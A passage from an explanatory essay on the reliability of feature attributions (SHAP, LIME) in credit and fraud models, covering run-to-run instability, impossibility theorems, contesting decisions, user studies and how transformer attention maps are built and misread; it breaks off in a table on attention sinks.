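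*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) reports "zero estimation variability" for the method, since it doesn't sample coalitions. However, weighting branches by training records makes the attributions depend on a tree's structure as well as its predictions. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) analyses this effect in detail.

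For example, suppose a model outputs 1 for people who have both a low income and a missed payment, and 0 for everyone else. Half of the training records have a low income, half have a missed payment, and 40 percent have both. Two trees make identical predictions, but one splits on income first and the other on missed payments first. For an applicant with both problems, the first tree gives income a SHAP value of 0.45 and missed payments 0.15, and the second gives the reverse. Marginal sampling gives each feature 0.30 with either tree. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) constructs a case in which a feature's SHAP value is positive with one tree and negative with an equivalent tree.

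A second version, interventional TreeSHAP, avoids this by using marginal sampling, so its results depend only on the model's predictions. The computation required is proportional to the number of background records, while the variance of the error is inversely proportional to it. Filom and colleagues report that the software's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 records. For models whose trees use the same feature and threshold at every split on a level, such as CatBoost models, they derive a formula that uses the whole training set without this added computation.

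### Explainers trained to predict attributions

The fifth approach is to train a second model, called an amortised explainer, that takes an applicant's record and outputs the attributions directly. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert (2021) train such a model on KernelSHAP's weighted regression loss, averaged over many people and coalitions, so training doesn't require exact Shapley values. The raw outputs may not add up to the required total. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) describes one remedy, which is to divide the gap equally among the attributions afterwards. If three attributions fall 0.03 short in total, each one gets another 0.01.

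Most of the computation happens before the first explanation. After that, explaining each applicant's result takes one pass through the explainer, which Jethani and colleagues found to be orders of magnitude faster than estimating each case separately. Fraud detection systems often have only milliseconds per transaction, so Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used amortised explainers for all eight versions of Shapley values in their study. They checked the results against KernelSHAP with a large sample. For the version that matched best, the two methods agreed on the top feature about 90 percent of the time.

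The remaining error is harder to notice than sampling error because the trained explainer returns the same output every time, so repeating a run can't reveal a mistake.

### How much repeated runs disagree

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how often SHAP explanations change from run to run. They used four tabular datasets: German Credit (988 people, 16 features), Diabetes (392 people, 8 features), ACS Income (45,960 people, 8 features) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 people, 10 features). They trained a decision tree, a random forest, an XGBoost model (another tree ensemble) and two neural networks on each dataset. One of the neural networks was an FT-Transformer, which applies the transformer design to tables.

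The study used 100 background records, as is common in the official SHAP tutorials. To separate the sources of variation, it first kept the trained model fixed and drew new background records for each of five runs, then kept the explainer's settings fixed and retrained the model with different random seeds. Five runs form ten pairs, so each person in the test set contributes ten comparisons. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets, while rerunning the explainer caused more on the two large ones.

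For the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, with the model fixed and random background records, the leading feature differed in 42.9 percent of run pairs. For 67.7 percent of people, the leading feature was not the same in all five runs. KernelSHAP's budget of 1,024 covers every coalition of ten features, so the background records are the most likely cause. Results were much more stable on German Credit and Diabetes, where the feature with the largest average attribution ranked first in about 96 to 97 percent of runs.

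A prediction's explanation can vary between runs even when the model is confident. In German Credit, the model was 94 percent sure that one applicant was a bad risk. One run gave credit amount, existing credits and loan duration as the top three features, while another gave savings, checking account status and credit history. Over five runs, existing credits ranged from 2nd to 11th place. This is an extreme example, since three features stayed near the top for the median applicant.

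**Distance measures can miss changes in the ranking of features.** A common way to compare two explanations is to square the difference in each attribution, add up the squares and take the square root. By this measure, the share of run pairs above the study's threshold rounded to 0 percent for every dataset and model. Suppose one run gives debt 0.051 and income 0.049, and the next gives the reverse. The distance is only 0.003, but the main reason given in a letter would change from debt to income.

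The thresholds exaggerate this contrast somewhat. Hwang and colleagues derive the distance threshold from a random model that spreads a total of 0.4 over the features, which gives about 0.125 for ten features. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations from random backgrounds were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from those that used the full training data, so the threshold was very hard to reach. For the top three features, replacing just one counted as a change. The 42.9 percent figure involves no threshold, so this doesn't affect it.

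The figure also covers all 9,000 people in the test set, and the study doesn't give a separate one for people whom a lender would have turned down, so it can't be read as an error rate for rejection letters. Only 6.7 percent of people in the data had serious payment problems, so most of the test set probably had low scores close to the average. Such scores leave little to divide among the features, so small changes easily reorder the features.

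K-Means groups similar records and uses one typical point per group as the background. The results barely change between runs, but the typical points can produce a different average output from the records they represent. Suppose a model outputs 1 for loans above $50,000 and 0 otherwise, and the background has loans of $10,000, $20,000, $30,000 and $80,000. The average output is 0.25. If K-Means replaces all four loans with their mean, $35,000, the output is 0. Every run then consistently explains the applicant's score relative to 0 instead of the correct baseline of 0.25.

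For the decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features differed from those found using the full training data as background in 89 percent of comparisons with K-Means backgrounds and 6 percent with random backgrounds.

The study has several limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. The main results use one background size, and the ten run pairs per person aren't independent because they share runs. The thresholds depend on assumptions about what random disagreement looks like. On German Credit, the software sampled only 1,024 of the 65,536 possible coalitions, and its seed setting didn't control which ones, so the study can't separate the two sources of sampling error there. Some neural networks also gave slightly different outputs in the runs with the full training data, which makes comparisons with those runs less reliable. This doesn't affect the decision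 tree figures.

### What would make the results more stable

Larger background datasets make repeated runs considerably more consistent. For the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 records reduced the share of run pairs with different top-three features from 49 to 19 percent. On Diabetes, using the full training data reduced disagreement to about zero. On German Credit, 9 to 13 percent of run pairs for the neural networks disagreed even with the full data, because KernelSHAP was still sampling coalitions.

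One run over the 9,000 people took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or just under 10 seconds per person. If the time grows in proportion to the size of the background, a background of 1,600 records would take about two and a half minutes per person. This is too slow for screening card payments, but seems reasonable for a letter about a declined loan. Fixing the random seed takes no extra computing time and makes every run identical, but it only hides the variation, since another seed might have given another reason.

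Exact methods for tree models, such as TreeSHAP, remove some sources of variation but not others. Hwang and colleagues didn't test TreeSHAP, because they wanted to use the same explainers for every type of model.

| Can this change the explanation? | KernelSHAP | Interventional TreeSHAP | TreeSHAP with branch shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing different coalitions | Yes, unless the budget covers all | No | No |
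| Drawing different background records | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same predictions from a different tree layout | No | No | Yes |
| Retraining the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A lender that runs interventional TreeSHAP with a fresh sample of background records each time would therefore still get varying results. Using the same large background set for every run would prevent this.

No explainer can remove the variation that comes from retraining a model. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) ranked the features of 100 credit card default models. The borrower's credit limit was always first or second, but one feature about repayment status ranged from 15th to 61st. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared 50 models that differed only in their random seeds and found that the order of 23 percent of feature pairs was unstable. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode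 Classification* (2026), retrained tree ensembles kept most of their top five features (an average overlap of 0.76 to 0.80, where 1 means identical sets), while a neural network's overlap was only 0.38.

These differences aren't necessarily mistakes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) discusses the Rashomon effect, in which models with nearly the same accuracy rely on different features. Two explanations can then differ even though each is faithful to its own model. An applicant may still get different reasons when the lender updates its model, even if her finances and the decision stay the same.

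Hwang and colleagues recommend **reporting a distribution** for each feature, giving the median attribution, the range of attributions and ranks, and how often the feature was in the top three. A feature that makes the top three in at least four of five runs belongs to a "stable core", though they don't claim that four out of five is a safe cut-off. The applicant with the 94 percent score had no stable core. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) proposes estimating the spread with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples data already collected. I think a developer or auditor would find such a report useful. An applicant needs a definite reason, so for her it is better to use repeated runs to catch unstable explanations before the letter goes out.

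### When different methods disagree

Different methods can give conflicting explanations even without sampling noise. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each input. They used enough samples for the LIME and KernelSHAP results to stabilize, so sampling noise can't explain much of the disagreement.

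For a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on the German Credit dataset, which has more features. They disagreed even more for a news article classifier, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same positions.

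*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that "which method is correct?" is usually the wrong question, because each method defines contribution differently. It proposes a ten-item checklist so that studies state their definitions. In practice, people seem to choose methods by reputation. When Krishna and colleagues showed participants conflicting explanations, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 percent of the disagreements that involved it. Of the responses about resolving conflicts, 86 percent described either an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or no way to decide.

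*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model itself so that explanation methods agree more. This could spare users from having to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about what drives the output.

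## What a feature attribution does and does not establish

A SHAP value can be exact and the same on every run, and still be easy to misread. In the loan example, the applicant's missed payments had an attribution of 0.267. A reader could take this number in at least four ways:

| Reading | What it would mean here |
|---|---|
| Contribution relative to a background | Missed payments account for 0.267 of the 0.50 between her score and the average |
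| Effect of changing the input | The model would give her a lower score if she had missed fewer payments |
| Cause in the world | Missing payments makes people more likely to default |
| Evidence that the decision was right | The lender had good grounds to decline her |

Only the statement about contribution follows from the definition of a SHAP value, and it holds only for the background data and value function the analyst chose. The other statements may well be true of this applicant, but they need other evidence.

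### What happens when an input changes

A feature's contribution can differ from its effect even in a model with one input, where there are no correlations or interactions. In such a model, the SHAP value is the model's output minus its average output over the background dataset.

Suppose x is an applicant's debt on a scale from 0 to 1, the background data are spread evenly over that range, and the risk score is f(x) = x. An applicant at x = 0.5 gets a score of 0.5, which is also the average, so her debt gets an attribution of 0. This zero means that her debt is average, but her debt still affects her score, which would fall by 0.1 if she reduced x to 0.4.

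The sign can also mislead, because a positive attribution does not establish that raising the feature's value would raise the score. For example, f(x) = 1 − 4(x − 0.5)² peaks at x = 0.5 and has an average of 0.667. At x = 0.6 the score is 0.96 and the attribution is +0.293, but raising x to 0.7 lowers the score to 0.84. The attribution is the same at x = 0.4, where raising x slightly does raise the score.

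In a linear model with marginal sampling, the attribution is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, so a reader who knows the average can work out the feature's effect. This fails only when the feature is at its average, as in the debt example. Attributions from curved models can't be converted this way.

### Impossibility theorems

The attribution depends on the model's average output, and most of that average comes from people unlike the applicant. Here are four models with one input, again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an applicant at 0.5:

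| Model | Output for x from 0.4 to 0.6 | Output elsewhere | Average output | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | x | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | x | 0 | 0.1 | +0.4 |
| C | x | 1 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| D | 1 − x | 0 | 0.1 | +0.4 |

A, B and C respond identically to small changes in the applicant's x but have three different attributions. B and D have the same attribution but respond to these changes in opposite directions.

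Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can happen at any applicant's position and with any number of features. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is the efficiency axiom under another name. Linearity means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties. The theorem also needs two assumptions:

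- The feature can take any value in a range around the applicant's, and some of the background data lie outside the range of changes that the analyst is asking about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any of the ways in question near the applicant and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

Suppose an analyst uses attributions to judge whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature. According to the theorem, her worst-case chance of being right when the output rises and her worst-case chance of being right when it falls add up to at most 1, the total she would get by flipping a coin.

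Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example of this kind of conclusion from Liu and colleagues (2021), who studied which patients cancer trials should admit. Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's survival result. A value near zero can't guarantee this, for the same reason as in the debt example.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show how often attributions mislead about the models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in the simple models f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, with certain backgrounds, the signs differ in 25 to 50 percent of models. For example, if n = 2, the background values average 0 and their squares average 0.75, the attribution is 0.25a − 1 and the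 slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31 percent of the time.

They then tested neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each and explaining 20 test cases per network. To determine the correct answers, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and recorded the output. In almost all the experiments, SHAP was close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Simple gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, as expected, since they measure behaviour near the case and the tests involved small changes. On images, every method was close to random guessing. The networks were small and the study didn't include tree ensembles, so the results may not carry over directly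 to credit models.

The most direct way to find out what a change would do is to make it and run the model again. Testing one proposed change for one applicant takes a single run, but a broader search takes more. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether changes of up to 5 percent in ten features can move the output by more than 1 percent, with a detection rate above 90 percent. This estimate assumes a limit on how quickly the output can change, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. Even so, 20,000 runs is fewer than the 102,400 that KernelSHAP needs for one applicant with 1,024 coalitions and 100 background records.

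The theorem does not cover decision trees because their outputs change in steps. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) covers them with a different argument. The paper calls an explanation informative if it lets someone who already knows the prediction rule out at least some combinations of predictions that the model might otherwise have made for other people.

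SHAP values with marginal sampling are provably completely uninformative about trees of unlimited depth. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with hers. A deep enough tree can put each other applicant in a branch so narrow that it contains no such input. Whatever the tree predicts for the other applicants, the rest of the tree can be arranged to give her the same SHAP values. The result still holds when SHAP values are provided for more applicants, as long as their number is finite.

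SHAP values become informative once the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth, because a tree of depth K can have at most 2ᴷ different outputs. For large ensembles this limit excludes very little, since a sum of 1,000 trees of depth 10 is equivalent to a single tree with a depth of up to 10,000. However, the negative result assumes continuous features, for which two people almost never have exactly the same value. Real credit data don't fit this assumption well, because many applicants have, for example, exactly two missed payments. Günther and colleagues also count only what a reader can rule out with certainty, and they leave open whether many explanations together could make some models improbable.

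Feature rankings are also limited when features are nearly interchangeable. One model may rely more on annual income while an equally accurate one relies more on monthly income. A single ranking for both models will therefore be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the two features unordered. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves a general version of this result in four lines, and the proof has been checked by computer.

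### The logic-based critique

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have argued since 2023 that SHAP values are wrong even as a measure of importance for the prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates the problem with a model that has two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1. If a is 1, the output is always 1. If a is 0, the output is −0.5 when b is 0 and 1.5 when b is 1. All four input combinations are equally likely, and the prediction to explain is the one where both inputs are 1.

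| Inputs present | Expected output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.75 |
| a | 1 |
| b | 1.25 |
| a and b | 1 |

Adding *a* first raises the expected output by 0.25, and adding it after *b* lowers it by 0.25, so its SHAP value, the average of the two changes, is 0. Adding *b* first raises the expected output by 0.5, and adding it after *a* changes nothing, so its SHAP value is 0.25. Yet as long as *a* stays at 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of *b*.

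The critique is based on a definition from logic. A set of features explains a prediction if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and if no smaller part of the set guarantees it. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. In the example, the only such set contains just a, so a is relevant and b is not.

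*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that a sound measure should give irrelevant features a score of zero, give relevant features a nonzero score and never rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that SHAP can get this ranking wrong for yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that this happens because SHAP uses every coalition, or set of features, which is reasonable in game theory, although some sets should have no bearing on an explanation.

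One objection is that these are toy examples. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that the number of counterexamples is enough evidence. Létoffé and colleagues add a model with continuous inputs and a continuous output in which the deciding feature again gets an attribution of 0 and the irrelevant one gets 0.5. These examples show that many kinds of model can produce such errors, but not how often a lender's model does.

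A defender of SHAP can also question the standard it is judged by. Létoffé and colleagues call a score "misleading" when it conflicts with their definition of relevance, but relevance is not part of Shapley's axioms. The 0.25 for b correctly reflects how the expected output changes when b is known and a may not be. That is enough for someone who only wants to divide the difference between the output and the average output among the features. But people probably read a zero as meaning that the feature played no part in the decision, and for a that would be badly wrong.

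The proposed repair keeps the Shapley formula and replaces the value function:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

In the example, a now gets 1 and b gets 0. Létoffé and colleagues report a proof that a feature's score is zero under this rule exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The rule also works for categories such as "approve" and "decline", so it can explain a decision, including the threshold, instead of a risk score. Fixing more features can never undo a guarantee, so no feature's score is negative, and the scores always add up to 1. They therefore can't show whether a feature raised or lowered an applicant's risk, or by how many points.

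Checking a guarantee over all possible inputs is too slow for complex models, so the tool nuSHAP checks it only against a sample, either of the model's behaviour or of the training data. If the sample is the training data, any feature whose value is unique to the applicant, such as an exact income, passes the check on its own, because no other record has the same value and a different decision. Conditional sampling has a similar weakness, as Sundararajan and Najmi's example with precise incomes showed.

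Létoffé and colleagues compared the top features from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, scoring their overlap from 0 to 1. The average overlap was below 0.5 on eight datasets and 0 on images of handwritten digits, but 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers. They call this essentially no correlation, which seems too strong given the results on the smallest datasets. The low overlap confirms that the choice of value function matters in practice, but it can't show which ranking is better because each tool uses its own definition of importance.

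### Causes in the world and correct decisions

SHAP takes a model and background data as inputs, and neither records what causes what. In Tiwari's loan model, interest rate had the largest average attribution. High rates may cause defaults by making repayments harder, or they may only be a sign of risk, because lenders charge more to people they already consider risky. The same model and data would produce the same SHAP values in either case. To find out whether cutting rates would prevent defaults, a lender would need an experiment, or data from borrowers whose rates differed for reasons unrelated to their risk.

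Günther and colleagues give a medical example. A doctor who sees a large contribution from one measurement may take it as a guide to what would happen if she treated the problem it indicates. But the attribution doesn't show how the model's prediction would change after treatment, or whether the patient's body would respond as the model predicts.

SHAP values don't provide evidence that a decision was right either, because the calculation never uses the true outcome. If the model wrongly gives a reliable borrower a score of 0.70, her attributions still add up to exactly 0.50. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) cites a survey by Tonekaboni and colleagues (2019) in which clinicians described explainability as a way to justify their decisions. An attribution can help a clinician describe what the model did, but it can't justify relying on the model, which requires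 knowing how often the model is right about similar patients.

Chaszczewicz also describes an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues (2018) with saliency maps, which are gradient-based attributions for images. They trained a network on handwritten digits with random labels, so it could classify new digits no better than by guessing. Most of the methods they tested still produced maps that looked much like those for a properly trained network. The experiment didn't involve SHAP, and some of the similarity may come from the structure of the network and the task rather than the explanation method. It still illustrates that a sensible-looking map is weak evidence that a model works.

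### Contesting a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish contesting a decision from recourse. Recourse means treating the decision as correct and telling a rejected loan applicant what to change before she applies again. Contesting the decision means arguing that it was wrong, and for this she needs evidence that, by the lender's own standards, should lead the lender to reverse it.

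Explanations provide little evidence that a particular decision is wrong. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve a loan applicant's chance of approval. This seems backwards to her, and she might take it as proof that the model is faulty. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if her intuition is correct and LIME's linear approximation fits the model well, the conflict shows only that the model is inaccurate somewhere among similar applications. Its prediction for her own may still be right. Most models make errors somewhere, so the conflict gives the lender no reason to change its decision.

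They reach similar conclusions about counterfactual explanations (cases close to the one being explained but with the opposite decision) and anchors (rules under which nearby cases nearly always get the same decision). They discuss Shapley values only briefly. They think one version, which uses counterfactual cases, can't reliably reveal even a nearby error because it depends so heavily on predictions for distant cases.

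An attribution often leaves out information that would help the applicant, such as whether the inputs were correct. In the constructed example, the agent recorded her debt burden as 45 percent of income when it was 25 percent. SHAP computes its attributions from the recorded figure without checking it. Freiesleben and colleagues propose **what-if access**, which would let her run the model on a limited number of inputs of her choice. If the model returned 0.35 for a debt burden of 25 percent, below the threshold of 0.50, then she should have got the loan under the lender's own rule. The lender could reject this argument only by doubting its own model. If the model returned 0.55, correcting the error wouldn't be enough to reverse the decision.

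What-if access therefore helps when a recorded value is wrong, the applicant can prove the right one, and the correction changes the decision. She also has to find out that the lender recorded 45 percent, so a list of the values the model received could be more useful to her than their attributions.

SHAP values for the lender's model also don't show what other, equally good models would have decided. If the lender trained 100 models in the same way and with similar accuracy, 30 of them might approve her. At least 30 of the 100 would then be wrong about her, because the approvals and the declines can't both be right. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that she should know this figure. It is a reason to review her case, although it describes how the lender chooses a model and doesn't prove that this model was wrong.

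The model may also lack the most important information. An applicant with eight months in her job might have a signed contract for the next five years, but if the model has no feature for contracts, no attribution can include it. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend letting people submit new evidence, especially when the model predicts poorly or is uncertain about them. Someone at the lender then has to judge how much the contract matters, because what-if access only lets her change inputs that the model already has.

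All this costs money, and what-if access may reveal commercial secrets. But relying only on the lender's explanation is also risky, because whoever controls the model or the background data can make the attributions misleading.

### Experiments with people

Explanations that fall short of proof might still help people make better decisions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran one of the more detailed tests of this, comparing eight versions of Shapley values. Each participant labelled cases as risky or not, some with an explanation and some without. Participants always saw the model's score, and the explanation added a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short reasons based on them.

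The results include odds ratios, where 1 means no difference from having no explanation. For accuracy, they ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 across the eight versions, and none was reliably different from 1. For confidence, they ranged from 1.02 to 1.58:

| Version of Shapley values | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional sampling | 0.99 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual cases as background | 1.02 | 1.55 |
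| Average values as baseline | 1.05 | 1.49 |
| Marginal sampling | 0.76 | 1.11 |
| Uniform sampling | 0.84 | 1.02 |

When explanations used conditional sampling, the odds of reporting a higher level of confidence were 1.58 times as high as without an explanation, while accuracy hardly changed. The increases in confidence with marginal and uniform sampling were too small to distinguish from chance. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

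Sparser explanations, in which a few features account for most of the attribution, were associated with lower confidence. This is unexpected, because designers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use. The study didn't vary sparsity independently, so this is only a correlation. Every participant also saw a chart with four bars, so the study didn't test whether people prefer shorter lists.

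The absence of a benefit is less certain than the study's wording suggests. The highest odds ratio for accuracy, 1.19, has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7, so a moderate improvement is still possible. Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. On four of the five datasets, at most about one in eight participants reported knowing the field. Someone who doesn't know what a normal transaction looks like may be unable to tell that an explanation is odd.

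Five of the seven authors list an affiliation with Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection software, and the others are at the University of Porto. A vendor has little to gain from reporting that explanations don't improve accuracy, so the affiliation is not an obvious reason to distrust the main result. Outsiders can't repeat the part of the study that uses Feedzai's private transaction data, but the records of the participants' decisions are public.

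In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that people judging individual cases with an AI system could outperform either the system or people alone, but that explanations didn't increase this gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

The clearest evidence of a benefit comes from an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the model before seeing any explanations, and only 3 did after LIME had highlighted the snow. There was no separate control group, and the flaw was easy to recognise once highlighted. But an explanation of the model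 is more directly relevant to the students' task, which was to judge whether the model was sound, than to the fraud reviewers' task of judging whether a case was risky.

### Where attributions are still useful

Attributions suit debugging because a developer can check each lead and drop it if it is wrong. Günther and colleagues also think an explanation can be a useful heuristic for debugging and exploratory data analysis, even without any guarantee.

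Marginal sampling gives an unused feature an attribution of exactly zero, so a forbidden feature with a nonzero attribution must affect the model's output for some inputs, unless the difference is sampling error. But a feature the model does use can also get zero, as happened with the applicant with average debt, so an auditor can use SHAP to detect the use of a forbidden feature but not to rule it out.

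Attributions are also good for finding data leakage, which happens when the training data contain information that won't be available at the time of the decision. Suppose a table of past loans includes the number of calls from the debt collection department. Borrowers get these calls only after they fall behind, so a model that uses them will look very accurate in tests and fail on new applicants. The feature would probably come near the top of a SHAP ranking. The developer can then quickly check when the lender fills in that field and, if it is after the loan decision, remove it and retrain the model.

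A lender that has to give reasons for a refusal can use attributions to draft them. The software selects the features that raised the applicant's score the most and turns them into short statements, such as "two missed payments in the past two years". Before sending the letter, the lender can replace these values with acceptable ones, one at a time, and run the model again after each change. If the score hardly changes, the lender should re-examine the reason. Two problems that are each enough for a refusal can mask each other, so the lender should also try changing them together. The lender should check the values against the original documents too.

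## What an attention map displays

An attention map might show which line of the bank statements led the loan agent to record a debt burden of 45 percent instead of 25, because it consists of numbers that the language model computed while processing the file. SHAP values for the risk model can't show this.

### One attention head, step by step

A transformer keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token and updates these vectors layer by layer. Attention heads are the only parts that move information from one token's vector to another's. Each head multiplies every token's vector by three tables of trained numbers, which produces three new vectors called the query, the key and the value. For the token that the model is currently processing, the head then does the following:

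1. It compares the token's query with the key of every token, multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Dividing by the square root of the key's length gives one attention score per token.
2. It converts the scores into attention weights with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.
3. It multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds up the results.

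Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, write this for all tokens at once as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Models that write text also apply a causal mask, which sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity. Their weights are then zero, so each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it.

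In this example, which uses invented numbers, the agent has written "We have decided to" and the next word will be "approve" or "decline". The model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The example covers one head in the last layer and only three tokens from the loan file: "Applicant" at the top of the form, "missed" in the bank statements and "months" in the employer's letter. The query is (2, 1, 0, 1). Keys have a length of 4, so the head divides each query-key dot product by 2, the square root of that length.

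| Token | Key | Query × key | Attention score | Attention weight | Value vector's effect on "decline" at full weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | (1, 1, 3, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.067 |
| missed | (0, 1, 5, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | 2.0 | 0.489 |
| months | (1, −1, 2, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.5 | 0.045 |

A heatmap of the weights would give "Applicant" the darkest colour, but "missed" adds about seven times as much to the logit for "decline" as "Applicant" does. The weight determines how much of a value vector the head passes on, but the effect on the logit also depends on what the vector contains. Giving each value vector a single fixed effect is a simplification that roughly holds only in the last layer. In earlier layers, the head's output is processed further before it affects any logit.

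Dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate. Vaswani and colleagues used keys of length 64. If the entries of the queries and keys are random with a variance of 1, their dot products have a standard deviation of 8 before the division. Without the division, the scores of 2, 1 and 0 would be 16, 8 and 0, and "Applicant" would get nearly all the weight (0.9997).

Each layer has several heads (eight in the original transformer) that run in parallel, each with its own trained parameters. The layer combines their outputs and adds the result to the token's vector, a step called a residual connection. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. An attention map leaves out these feed-forward networks. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) cites research that found language models store factual knowledge in them.

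### From billions of weights to one heatmap

For a file of 10,000 tokens, a single head computes about 50 million weights, and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads computes about 51 billion. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes two common ways to display a head's weights, as a coloured grid or as lines connecting pairs of tokens. Either display can show only a small selection or a summary of the weights, so someone has to choose what to include.

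One choice in making an attention map is which output token to examine, and it is easy to be off by one position. The model predicts "decline" while processing the previous word, "to", so the weights for that decision are the ones at "to". The weights at "decline" are used to predict the word that follows. If the letter says "we are unable to approve your application", it isn't obvious which token counts as the decision.

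The choice of layer matters because attention patterns change with depth. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a small six-layer model to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. Its attention weights differed clearly between tokens in the first few layers but were almost uniform above the third. In the much larger Llama-2-7B, the attention weight on the first token starts low and rises sharply at about layer 2, according to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026).

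Heads within a model also differ in which parts of a text they weight highly. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, a report on an American football game and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. While the model wrote its answer, one head in layer 19 gave high weights to "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of the kicker's three field goals. A head in layer 6 and another in layer 25 gave high weights to parts of the report that seemed unrelated.

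Most heatmaps combine several heads, usually by taking the average or the maximum. Suppose three heads each have weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for the three tokens in the loan file, and a fourth has 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10. Averaging the heads gives the tokens about 0.70, 0.24 and 0.06, while taking the maximum gives 0.90, 0.80 and 0.10.

| How the heatmap combines the heads | Applicant | missed | months |
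|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Average without "Applicant", rescaled to 1 | – | 0.79 | 0.21 |

The average makes "missed" look like a minor influence, the maximum puts it almost level with "Applicant", and removing "Applicant" makes it dominant. The colour scale is another choice. Cohen-Wang and colleagues divided each head's weights by its largest weight for their illustration, which makes the pattern within a head easy to see but makes a head whose largest weight is 0.02 look as decisive as one whose largest weight is 0.90. A heatmap in an audit file is hard to interpret unless these settings are recorded with it.

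### Attention sinks

The first token very often gets the most weight, whatever it is. An attention sink is a token that draws a lot of attention despite carrying little information. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80 percent of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B went to the marker that opens the text.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured how common sinks are. They counted a head as having one if the first token's average weight was above 0.3:

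| Model | Heads with a sink, ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
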